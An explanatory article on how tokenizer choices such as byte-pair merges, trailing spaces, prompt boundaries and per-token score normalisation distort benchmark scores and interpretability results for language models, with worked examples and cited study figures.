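# How tokenization distorts evaluations and interpretability studies of language models

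## How can a tokenizer distort a measurement?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and tokenization splits text into the units it predicts, called tokens. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments, single characters and punctuation. A tokenizer splits a string into tokens and can join them back into a string. Each token has a number that selects a vector (a list of values the model learned in training), and the model computes only with these vectors. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns the word "one" after a space into the number 530, so the model's input does not include the individual letters o, n and e.

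Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and study the models' internal computations in interpretability research. In both fields, they usually draw conclusions about words, answers, skills or biases, but take their measurements on tokens. This mismatch is harmless most of the time, but in a number of documented cases it has changed the result.

### How a vocabulary comes about

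Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted this algorithm from data compression so that translation systems could handle rare words with a limited vocabulary. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text into a new symbol.

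The text in the toy example contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word ends in a marker, written here as "·", so the starting vocabulary is ten letters and the marker. The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, in "newest" and "widest". Two other pairs are equally frequent, so the algorithm takes the one encountered first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
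|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

To tokenize a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. The word "lowest" becomes two tokens, "low" and "est·", even though it never occurred in the text, while "lower", which did occur, becomes four tokens, "low", "e", "r" and "·". Frequency alone determines where words are split. The procedure also keeps "es" in the vocabulary, although the second merge absorbed every instance of it. Entries that rarely appear in training can become glitch tokens, which can trigger erratic output.

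Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per word. For the sixteen-word toy text, it is 5.9 before any merges, 3.4 after five and 1.75 after ten. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) credits the measure to a 2021 paper by Rust and colleagues. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so common English words usually take one token and rare words take several.

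Before the merging algorithm runs, a step called pre-tokenization usually splits the text into pieces, and the algorithm cannot merge across them. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite*, this means "New York" cannot become a single token under the usual rules, however often it appears in a text. The rules differ between models. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while that of BLOOM, a multilingual model, can keep it as a single token. GPT-4's tokenizer splits runs of digits into groups of up to three, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", and some others split numbers into single digits. These rules determine the units a model has to work with when it adds or spells.

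A tokenizer also needs a rule for spaces, because the tokens must join back into the exact string and a separate token for each space would add one token for nearly every word. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by convention, pre-tokenization cuts just to the left of the space, so the space stays with the word that follows. This produces leading-space tokens such as "_D", where the underscore stands for the space, which are distinct from tokens such as "D". In GPT-2's vocabulary, "_one" is number 530 and "one" is number 505. The numbers don't show that the two tokens are the same word, so the model has to learn the connection from text. This is why the space before an answer letter can matter on a multiple-choice test.

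### One string, many token sequences

A vocabulary usually allows several ways to write the same string. For example, "_cat" could be the single token "_cat", or "_" and "cat", or "_", "c" and "at" (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The number of ways grows exponentially with the string's length. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, counted 78 token sequences for "Hello, world" in GPT-2's vocabulary.

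Many token sequences can spell the same string, but the tokenizer produces only one of them, called the canonical tokenization, and models are normally trained only on that one. Models still give every other sequence some probability, typically small, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. Findings differ on how small. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the total for the string. Vieira and colleagues scored 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text with four models and found that including the non-canonical sequences made the text significantly more probable. For a short answer, the probability of the canonical sequence is usually a fair approximation of the string's total, but problems arise when a test forces a different sequence on the model.

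### From next-token probabilities to a score

At each position a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer string is the product of these next-token probabilities. For an answer made of tokens c₁ to cₙ:

P(answer | prompt) = P(c₁ | prompt) × P(c₂ | prompt, c₁) × … × P(cₙ | prompt, c₁, …, cₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the answer's probability is their product, 0.2. Evaluators usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum a log-likelihood. Since no probability exceeds one, adding another token can lower the total but not raise it.

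There are two main ways to turn this into a test score. In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator supplies the possible answers, computes the probability of each after the question, and counts the model as right if the correct one has the highest probability. The possible answers may be letters (A, B, C, D) or the full texts of the answers. In generative scoring, the model writes a reply, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), log-likelihoods are more common for models fresh from pretraining, which lack a question-and-answer format, while matching generated text is standard for models with further training. Many commercial interfaces do not release the probabilities, so evaluators can use only the generated text (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible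 Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024).

Such scoring choices can change how models rank. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six two-billion-parameter Norwegian models under two scoring setups, and the second ranking largely reversed the first (a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 would be a complete reversal). The setups differed in five ways, two of which involve tokens: whether the candidates were letters or full answers, and whether the evaluators divided each log-likelihood by the answer's length in characters. The comparison does not separate the effect of these two differences from that of the other three.

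### Scoring errors and misattributions

A tokenization confound is a tokenizer effect that researchers mistake for the ability, bias or mechanism they set out to measure. Many format effects are not tokenization confounds. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% on an easy science test when the candidate answers were written in full and 26.5%, about chance, when they were letters. The lower score was misleading because the model's completions showed that it was failing to follow the letter format, but nothing in the result suggests that the tokenizer caused this failure.

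Some tokenization confounds are scoring errors, in which the model has an ability but the procedure measures it incorrectly. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "_one" as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005. In the training text, the space before "one" was normally part of the token "_one", so a separate space token is strong evidence that some other word comes next. A benchmark with a stray space at the end of this prompt would mark GPT-2 wrong even though it can complete the proverb.

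Tokenization can distort a measurement even when the prompt contains no mistake. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, compare "I was a matron in France" with "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokenizer splits "matron" into "_mat" and "ron", so the standard calculation multiplies the probability of "_mat" by a number no greater than one. "Matron" can therefore never be more probable than "mat", even though "mat" makes the sentence absurd. Because GPT-2's tokens have spaces at the front, the model predicts whether "mat" is a complete word only when it predicts the next token, so the penalty for the absurd word is counted against "in". Oh and Schuler instead counted the probability of the following space as part of the word before it. This reduced the size of a reading difficulty that psycholinguists estimate from GPT-2's probabilities,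 which means that part of the earlier estimate came from how probability was divided between words.

Other confounds are misattributions. The score is accurate and the tokenizer has changed what the model can do, but the study attributes the result to reasoning, bias or some internal circuit. Spelling tests are the standard example because many models miscounted the Rs in "strawberry".

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on several tasks, including counting the characters in a string. Without a reasoning step, counting accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. The number of tokens may not explain these drops, because words with more tokens are also longer, and longer words are harder to count. Comparing English words with random strings of the same length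 is a better test. Across all the tasks, only 25 of 197 such comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those, despite being unfamiliar. Tokens averaged 3.2 characters in English but only 1.9 in random strings, so the result is consistent with models losing track of letters within a token.

The cleanest test keeps the string and the model fixed and changes only the split. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) explains that every version then decodes to the same text, so any difference in results must come from the segmentation. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Feeding it single characters instead of canonical tokens raised its letter-counting accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%, so the tokenizer does cause some miscounts. It is very unlikely to be the only cause,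 since more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong and the same change lowered the model's score by 15.3 points on CUTE, another benchmark of spelling and string manipulation. The model also wasn't trained on single-character input, so the experiment can't show how well a model trained that way would count.

Whether any of this is an error depends on the question being asked. People who use a model also use its tokenizer, and the widely used evaluation library maintained by Biderman and colleagues treats the two "as a single system being evaluated". For a firm that wants an assistant to check serial numbers, a poor spelling score is accurate. Concluding from that score that the model cannot count, or reasons badly in general, is a misattribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance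 (how the capacity shows on a given occasion), and lists tokenization among the things that affect performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always reading a failed test as a missing competence.

Some direct evidence suggests that spelling is a poor proxy for general ability. Lopardo and colleagues compared 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and found that spelling and string-manipulation scores were mostly weak predictors of performance on other tasks. The only significant correlation depended on a single Farsi task of 40 items. The models were small, with about a billion parameters not counting their vocabularies, and the pattern may differ in large ones.

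A good spelling score can also mislead. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025, leading models correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" when asked directly but could still fail on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra R. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the famous question itself. A correct answer to that question therefore doesn't show that a model can identify the letters in its tokens.

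### Where the tokenizer enters a study

Tokenization is most likely to distort a measurement at the join between prompt and answer. Log-likelihood scoring often tokenizes the two separately and then concatenates the tokens. Biderman and colleagues warn that, with most widely used tokenizers, this is not guaranteed to give the same result as tokenizing the whole text at once. Xu and colleagues give an example of the partial token problem, in which the prompt ends inside what would have been a single token of the full text. They gave a small Llama model the prompt "natural language processin" and the continuation "g". Tokenized as one string, the text ends in the single token "_processing". Tokenized in two parts, it ends in "_process", "in" and "g", and its total probability is about 30 million times lower, although the characters are identical.

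An evaluator also has to choose whether to add up log-likelihoods over tokens, average them per token, or divide the total by the number of characters or bytes. A raw sum tends to favour short answers. Tokenization can also change the task itself. One model may predict the three-digit answer to an addition problem as a single token, while another has to predict it piece by piece. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) argues that a comparison between two such models mixes reasoning ability with a difference in what they have to predict. Of the 120 papers it surveyed, 11 mentioned how the models they tested tokenize numbers, and 83 compared models of both kinds without flagging the difference.

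Interpretability researchers face the same choice inside the model, where the unit of analysis is normally one token's vector at a given layer. A three-token word has three vectors per layer, so they must choose which one represents the word. The survey of arithmetic papers included an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. At the third layer, probes could already read all three digits of the result in models that write it as one token. In models that write it in pieces, probes could read the first digit to be produced, but their accuracy on the others was closer to chance. Anyone who compared the two groups without checking their vocabularies could mistake this difference for two ways of doing arithmetic.

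## How can a single space change a benchmark score?

The partial token problem, which some papers call the prompt boundary problem, arises because the end of a prompt is always the end of a token, even if the tokenizer would not have split the full text there. This does no harm as long as

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation)

where "encode" turns a string into its canonical tokens. If the two sides differ, the prompt has forced a token boundary that the model did not see at that point in training.

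In Xu and colleagues' example, the prompt "natural language processin" should be followed by "g". Llama 3.2 assigns a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ to the canonical token sequence and 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ to the sequence with a token boundary forced before the "g". The prompt ends in the tokens "_process" and "in", and the model then gives "g" a probability of only 0.002, although hardly any other letter makes sense there. The tokenizer always encoded "_processing" as one token in the training text, so whenever "_process" was followed by "in", the next letter was something other than "g". The model learned this pattern correctly and fails here because the prompt breaks it.

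A benchmark would register much less than the full ratio between these two totals. The 0.002 accounts for a factor of about 500, which is still large. The other factor, about 60,000, comes from the unusual split of the prompt itself, so an evaluator who scores an answer by its probability given the prompt doesn't count it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a longer prompt makes the obvious answer less likely. The small model OLMo 2 1B gives "_world" a probability of 3% after "Hello", but gives "ld" a probability of only 0.05% after "Hello wor".

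The end of a continuation can cause the same trouble. Xu and colleagues found that after "natural language" the Llama model gives "_processing" a probability of 0.788 and "_processin" a probability of 0.0000135, although any text that contains the longer string also contains the shorter one. (The correction for leading spaces that Oh and Schuler proposed deals with a related uncertainty about where a word ends.)

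In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space avoids most of this. Pre-tokenization splits text before each space, so such a prompt ends at a token boundary. A prompt that ends in punctuation can stop partway through a token. A reply in the forum thread *how tokenization influences prompting* gives the example of a prompt that stops at "http:". If the vocabulary contains "://" as one token, this prompt gets poor results because the model can no longer use that token.

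In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, the blogger Dynomight gave language models the record of a game up to the next move number, such as "1. e4 e5 2.", and had them supply the move. Open models played "much, much worse" when the prompt ended with a space, according to a passage that Cook quotes in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*. In a game record, the space before a move belongs to the same token as the start of the move, so a separate space token is out of place. The quoted passage gives no scores. Dynomight's main question was why most language models play chess so badly, which a follow-up post, summarised by Willison (2024) in *21st November 2024*, attributes mainly to the chat format.

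A multiple-choice score depends on which answer is most likely, so it can stay the same even when the probabilities fall. If a stray space made all four answers a thousand times less likely, the same answer would still rank first. Vieira and colleagues therefore define the problem in terms of probability ratios. If two possible continuations begin with the same text, such as a space, moving that text into the prompt should leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. An interface has the problem if the ratio changes. GPT-2 fails this test on the proverb about the kingdom of the blind, where the trailing space moves "ills" ahead of "one" and the model's preferred continuation becomes "ills of the world are seen". Experiments are needed to show whether a benchmark's answer letters also change order.

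### Scoring "D" or "_D"

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this on one of the most common kinds of multiple-choice evaluation. The prompt shows a question and its lettered options and ends in "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token. A space has to separate the colon from the letter. The evaluator can produce the same text either by ending the prompt with the space and scoring the token "D" (number 35 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary), or by ending the prompt at the colon and scoring "_D" (number 423), which includes the space.

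Published evaluations differ on whether to score the space together with the answer letter or put it in the prompt. The paper that introduced MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 test questions from 57 fields, scored the letter with its space. Several later studies put the space in the prompt. Lighteval, an evaluation library from the company Hugging Face, handles the space differently depending on the dataset.

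Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both ways on 15 open models, from GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters to Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. On MMLU, every model scored higher with "_D". The table shows accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, "_D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, "_D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
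| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82 | 74.62 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.17 | 71.31 | 2.18 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |

Llama 3.1 8B gains the most, 2.46 points, and the average gain over all 15 models is about one point. That is enough to change which model ranks first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads by 0.38 points when the evaluator scores "D", and Qwen 2.5 72B leads by 0.64 points when it scores "_D". The only other pair to change places is Gemma 3 4B and its instruction-tuned version, whose scores are also close.

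The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test considers only the questions that a model got right under one format and wrong under the other. The gains were statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, all except Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B. But a statistically significant gain is not necessarily meaningful. GPT-Neo's rise from 23.65% to 24.39% was significant, yet both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

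The researchers repeated the comparison on five more datasets: two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA. "_D" won 74 of these 75 comparisons and tied the other, although only 37 of the wins were significant. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, but its table of full results places it on TruthfulQA, where the model's score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. On HellaSwag, the same model rose from 76.7% to 78.0%. The largest gain on HellaSwag was for a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, which rose from 37.3% to 46.9%.

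The space also affected calibration, which is how closely the probability a model gives its answers matches how often they are right. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. On MMLU, the error fell for 12 of the 15 models when the researchers scored "_D", and ten of those drops were significant in a test on random resamples of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell to a fifth of its former size. It rose for the other three models, most clearly for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

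Further tests with Llama 3.1 8B show where the effect is strong and where it disappears:

| Version of MMLU | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, "_D" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Five worked examples first | 63.90 | 65.78 |
| Options listed before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 |
| Chinese translation | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| Hindi translation | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 69.64 | 70.11 |
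| Numbers instead of letters | 62.21 | 62.21 |

In the version with worked examples, the researchers tokenized every example answer in the same way as the final one. Five examples of a lone space followed by a letter did not eliminate the difference in accuracy. The researchers also shuffled the answer options, which earlier studies had identified as a source of unstable scores. Over six orders, accuracy with "D" stayed between 61.07% and 62.11%. Moving the space raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points in every order, a larger effect than changing the order had.

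With numeric labels the two scores are identical, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit. "Answer: 1" gives the same tokens whether the space belongs to the prompt or to the label. The numeric version is therefore a useful control, showing that the effect disappears when moving the space doesn't change the tokens. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer significant, though calibration error still fell from 6.36 to 3.75. The answer is usually settled by the end of the reasoning, so a small disturbance rarely changes which letter the model ranks first. The larger gaps in Chinese, in Hindi and with the options listed first are consistent with this, because the model was less sure of its answers in those cases.

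### Why the token with the space does better

The result is surprising because "D" should do better than "_D". In the list of options, each letter stands at the start of a line, with no space before it, so a model about to answer "D" has already seen that exact token in the prompt, but not "_D". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried to measure how much this should help by comparing the vectors that Llama 3.1 uses for the letters. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, "D" and "_D" have a similarity of only 0.56. The letters with spaces also resemble one another slightly more than the letters without ("_A" and "_D" are at 0.37, "A" and "D" at 0.30), which should make them harder to tell apart.

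One of the prompt variations tested the idea more directly by putting a space before every letter in the list, so that the options matched "_D" instead of "D". If matching tokens were important, accuracy with "_D" should have gone up and accuracy with "D" should have gone down. Instead, accuracy with "_D" fell slightly, from 63.93% to 63.25%, and accuracy with "D" rose slightly, from 61.47% to 61.89%.

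The formula at the start of this section gives a better explanation. The canonical tokenization of "Answer: D" ends in "_D", so this is the form that appeared in training. The tokenizer does not normally produce a lone space followed by "D". In Llama 3.1, a lone space normally comes before a digit, so at the end of a prompt it is evidence for a number and against all four letters. The evaluator then ranks the letters by the little probability they have left, and there is no reason to expect those probabilities to keep the right proportions. The researchers rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one, so their results show only the distortion between the letters and not the overall fall. They did not measure this mechanism directly, but it would explain both the modest loss of accuracy and the worse calibration.

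Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend scoring "_D" and ranking models only on that basis. The strongest argument for this is that the tokenizer would produce "_D". The higher scores are a weak argument, since the purpose of a benchmark is not to make models look good. Because the right token depends on the tokenizer, evaluators should not use a leading-space token for every answer label. Doing so would be wrong for numbers in Llama 3.1. An evaluator can find the right tokens by tokenizing the prompt and the answer as one string and checking where the boundary falls.

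### Prompts that end in a complete word

The rule about trailing spaces works only in languages that put spaces between words, and only when the boundaries that matter fall at those spaces. Xu and colleagues looked at three kinds of text that don't meet these conditions. Chinese has no spaces between words, and a tokenizer can merge the end of one word with the start of the next. Some vocabularies have a single token for 是一个 ("is a"), so a prompt that ends in 是 ("is") stops inside a token. German joins words into compounds such as "Eigelb" (egg yolk), which consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokenizer splits it into "_E", "igel" and "b". In code, a run of punctuation such as "():" is often one token.

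To find out how common this is, the researchers used separate programs to find the words in 1,000 Wikipedia articles each for Chinese and German, then counted the word boundaries that fell inside a token. In Chinese, the share was 14% to 25%, depending on the tokenizer. A larger Chinese vocabulary did not necessarily lower the share. Llama 3 has about 4,300 Chinese tokens and Tencent's Hunyuan about 45,000, and both had shares close to 25%. In German, the share was 3% to 8% for five of the seven tokenizers, but above 37% for Llama 3 and Hunyuan, higher than in Chinese. For code, the researchers counted the boundaries after punctuation marks in six programming languages. Between 50% and 68% of these fell inside a token with every tokenizer except Google's Gemma, where 16% to 33% did.

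They then built a test so easy that any failure would be hard to blame on the model's ability. The prompt contains a sentence, an instruction to repeat it, and the first part of the repetition. The model has to copy the rest. In one version, the supplied part ends at a word boundary that lies inside a token. In the control version, it ends at the token boundary just before that.

When the prompt ended inside a token, copying accuracy fell by between 61 and 96 points across all the models and kinds of text. Qwen3-32B copied the Chinese text correctly 93.9% of the time in the control version and 15.4% of the time when the prompt ended inside a token. On code, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.2% to 5.2%. The same model had the smallest drop in the study, from 88.4% to 27.1% on German. Some of the wrong continuations were close to the right one, with an added space, a skipped character or a phrase with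 the same meaning, but these count as errors when the task is to copy.

The paper is inconsistent about how much probability the correct token lost. The abstract gives three orders of magnitude, the introduction gives four for Chinese, and the caption of the main results table gives at least two. The table lists average differences in log-probability between −2.26 and −7.53. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the correct token became between 10 and 1,900 times less likely, which is one to three orders of magnitude. The loss reached four orders only in a supplementary test, in which Qwen3-32B translated sentences into Chinese and the difference was −9.59, or a factor of about 15,000. The size of the loss also doesn't reliably predict how far accuracy falls. Gemma-3-4B on code had the smallest loss in the table, about tenfold, but the largest fall in accuracy, from 99.6% to 4.0%.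 The model in this test always writes its most likely token, so it makes an error even if the correct token only drops to second place.

These figures apply only to prompts that end inside a token, because the test contains no others. Among Chinese prompts cut at random word boundaries, about one in four to one in seven would have the problem. The supplementary tests on translation and code completion showed smaller drops, of 31 to 71 points. Those tasks are more realistic, but they often have several good continuations, so the models matched the expected text less often even in the control version.

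Within each model family, larger models lost at least as much as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and therefore gives "g" a lower probability after "_process" and "in". If they are right, waiting for better models may not solve the problem. A change in training might help. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training to address this problem, but they published no comparison to show whether it worked.

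### Repairing the boundary

The simplest repair for a test with single-letter answers is to delete the trailing space. When the prompt has to end where it does, as in code completion, software can adjust the boundary while the model is running. The best-known method is token healing, which has four steps:

1. Tokenize the prompt.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Generate a new token, allowing only tokens that begin with the removed text.
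4. Generate the rest as usual.

For the proverb with the trailing space, token healing removes the space token and picks the most likely token that begins with a space. That token is "_one", and GPT-2 completes the proverb. Vieira and colleagues show that removing one token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", "_wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and picks the most likely token that begins with "l" after "_wor". That token is "l" again, so the prompt is unchanged and GPT-2 writes "worlwide".

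Exact methods start from the text instead of from one tokenization of it. The probability they aim for is

P(completion | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + completion) / P(text begins with prompt)

In principle, one could sample from this distribution by letting the model write texts from scratch and discarding those that don't begin with the prompt, but that would take far too long. Vieira and colleagues instead list every token sequence that covers the prompt, meaning that it spells out the whole prompt and only its last token may run past the end. For "Hello, worl" there are 36,608 such sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary. One of them, "Hello", "," and "_world", has 98% of the total probability, so the method finds the right continuation. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so in practice they keep only the most probable ones at each step.

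ByteSampler, the method of Hayase and colleagues, makes the list short by leaving out every sequence that the tokenizer would never produce. A sequence passes if decoding it into text and tokenizing that text again gives the same sequence back. With byte-pair encoding, it is enough to check each pair of neighbouring tokens, because a sequence is valid exactly when all its neighbouring pairs are. The method works as follows:

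1. Build a tree of the token sequences that cover the prompt.
2. Cut off every branch that contains an invalid pair. For "Hello wor", this removes "_wor" followed by "ld" and keeps "_world".
3. Have the model compute the probability of each sequence that is left.
4. Pick one of them at random in proportion to its probability, and let the model continue from there as usual.

The tree stays small because the tokenization is uncertain only near the end of the prompt. To predict just the next character instead of a whole continuation, the program adds up the probabilities of all the sequences in which that character comes next.

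Hayase and colleagues measured how many tokens the model had to process for random 100-character pieces of training text. It processed 23.5 tokens on average without any repair and 24.2 with ByteSampler. Listing every covering sequence would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens. An earlier exact method by Phan and colleagues needed 73 tokens, or 25.6 when it stored and reused intermediate results.

Xu and colleagues tried token healing and ByteSampler on their copying test. The results for Qwen3-32B, in percent correct, are typical:

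| Text | Prompt ends at a token boundary | Prompt ends inside a token | Same prompt, token healing | Same prompt, ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.92 | 15.36 | 99.08 | 100.00 |
| German | 89.45 | 16.43 | 83.16 | 100.00 |
| Code | 88.48 | 5.05 | 94.09 | 100.00 |

Both repairs can beat the control version because they give the model slightly more of the sentence. Token healing does worst in German, where the tokens at the end of a prompt, such as "_Ei", may have little in common with those of the full compound. ByteSampler's perfect scores show that the prompt boundary caused all the remaining failures, but only on a copying task, where the correct continuation is never in doubt.

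In a harder test on ordinary text, Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo 2 1B predict the next character. It was right 29.5% of the time with no repair, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. Removing two tokens instead of one raised token healing's accuracy to 76.3%, but removing four lowered it to 75.4%. The researchers believe that with four removed, the model often rebuilds the end of the prompt from unusual tokens, which hurts its predictions. In Chinese, where single characters are harder to predict, Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.8% with no repair, 49.2% with token healing and 52.7% with ByteSampler.

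ByteSampler is exact only if we ignore any probability the model gives to invalid sequences. Its check of neighbouring pairs works for byte-pair encoding but not for Unigram or WordPiece, two other common kinds of tokenizer. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) describes a more general way to convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities for other units, including whole words.

### Which evaluations are exposed

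Many current evaluations send a question to a chat model and grade its reply, and the partial token problem mostly doesn't affect them. A chat model's input contains special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. No ordinary token can run across them, so the model was trained on this kind of boundary, whatever character the question ends with. Xu and colleagues say that the problem has little impact on chat applications or on ordinary left-to-right generation in English.

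The protection ends when the evaluator writes the beginning of the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues began their instruction-tuned models' replies with "Answer:", and the space still made a difference. The effect was smaller than in the corresponding base model for three of the four pairs they tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the gain from "_D" was 2.46 points in the base model and 1.45 in the instruction-tuned one.

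Base models, which have had no chat training, are the most vulnerable to this effect because evaluators usually test them with log-likelihoods. Older results from these models are vulnerable too, since evaluators rarely reported where they put the space. A half-point difference between MMLU scores in two papers could come from the space alone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested no commercial models because they needed next-token probabilities.

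Prompts that end partway through a token can also affect code completion, even when the evaluator grades only the generated text, because a programmer can ask for a completion in the middle of a name or between two brackets. Constrained generation can have the same problem, because the software that forces the model's output into a fixed format may insert characters that end partway through a token. In tests that ask a model to continue a Chinese or Japanese text, the problem can occur wherever the text stops.

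Some recent tokenizers drop the rule against merging across spaces, which shortens token sequences by turning common phrases into single tokens. With these tokenizers, even an English prompt that ends in a complete word with no space after it can end inside a token.

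## How should an answer of several tokens be scored?

A test with lettered options needs only one probability per answer. When the candidate answers are words or sentences, the model gives a probability for every token, and the evaluator has to turn these into one score. Suppose the prompt is "The traveler lost the" and the candidates are "gift" and "souvenir". The tokenizer keeps "gift" as one token, and the model gives it a log-probability of −2.0. It splits "souvenir" into three tokens, with log-probabilities of −2.5, −0.3 and −0.1. With these invented numbers, which candidate scores higher depends on which of four common scoring rules the evaluator uses.

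| Score | "gift" | "souvenir" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | −2.0 | −2.5 | gift |
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.9 | gift |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −0.97 | souvenir |
| Mean per character | −0.50 | −0.36 | souvenir |

The sum is the log-likelihood of the full answer. Converted back into probabilities, it comes to 13.5% for "gift" and 5.5% for "souvenir". The evaluation library of Biderman and colleagues, lm-evaluation-harness, calls accuracy under this rule "acc". It also offers "acc_norm", for which it divides each sum by the answer's length in bytes. An English letter takes up one byte, so the last row of the table is also the score per byte. (The same division gives bits per byte, a measure for comparing models on whole texts.)

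"Souvenir" wins on the mean per token only because of how the tokenizer splits it. After the first piece, the other two are easy to guess, which raises the average. If another tokenizer kept the word whole and the model still gave it a probability of 5.5%, its single token would score −2.9 and "gift" would win. The sum and the mean per character would not change. This is a good reason to avoid the mean per token when comparing models with different tokenizers. It has still been a common choice. According to Biderman and colleagues, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 alternated between this mean and the raw sum from task to task.

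The mean log-probability per character doesn't depend on how the answer is split into tokens, but it favors long answers. An eight-letter word with a log-probability of −4.0 (a probability of 1.8%) ties with "gift" at −2.0 (13.5%). The evaluator, not the model, adds this adjustment, on the assumption that long answers deserve one of exactly this size.

### Scoring only the first token

First-token scoring is popular because it takes little compute. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, which is enough to score any number of one-token answers, while longer answers can need a run each. When the answers are letters, the first token is the whole answer, so the score leaves nothing out.

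When the answers are words, scoring only the first token fails if two candidates share that token. Suppose the candidates are "New York", "New Orleans" and "Boston", and the model gives "_New" a probability of 0.3 and "_Boston" 0.2. The first two candidates tie at 0.3, and both rank above "Boston". That ranking is wrong if "_York" and "_Orleans" each have a probability of 0.5 after "_New", because the full answers then have a probability of only 0.15 each. The probability of "_New" also includes other continuations, such as "New Zealand" and "New Year". Interpretability studies that track a single target token rely on the same simplification.

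A stricter alternative is to check whether the model would write the answer unaided. Biderman and colleagues define this as an exact match, which requires every token of the answer to be the model's most likely choice at its position. The check works for any number of tokens, but it gives only a yes or no, and it rejects an answer even if just one token was slightly less likely than the model's top choice.

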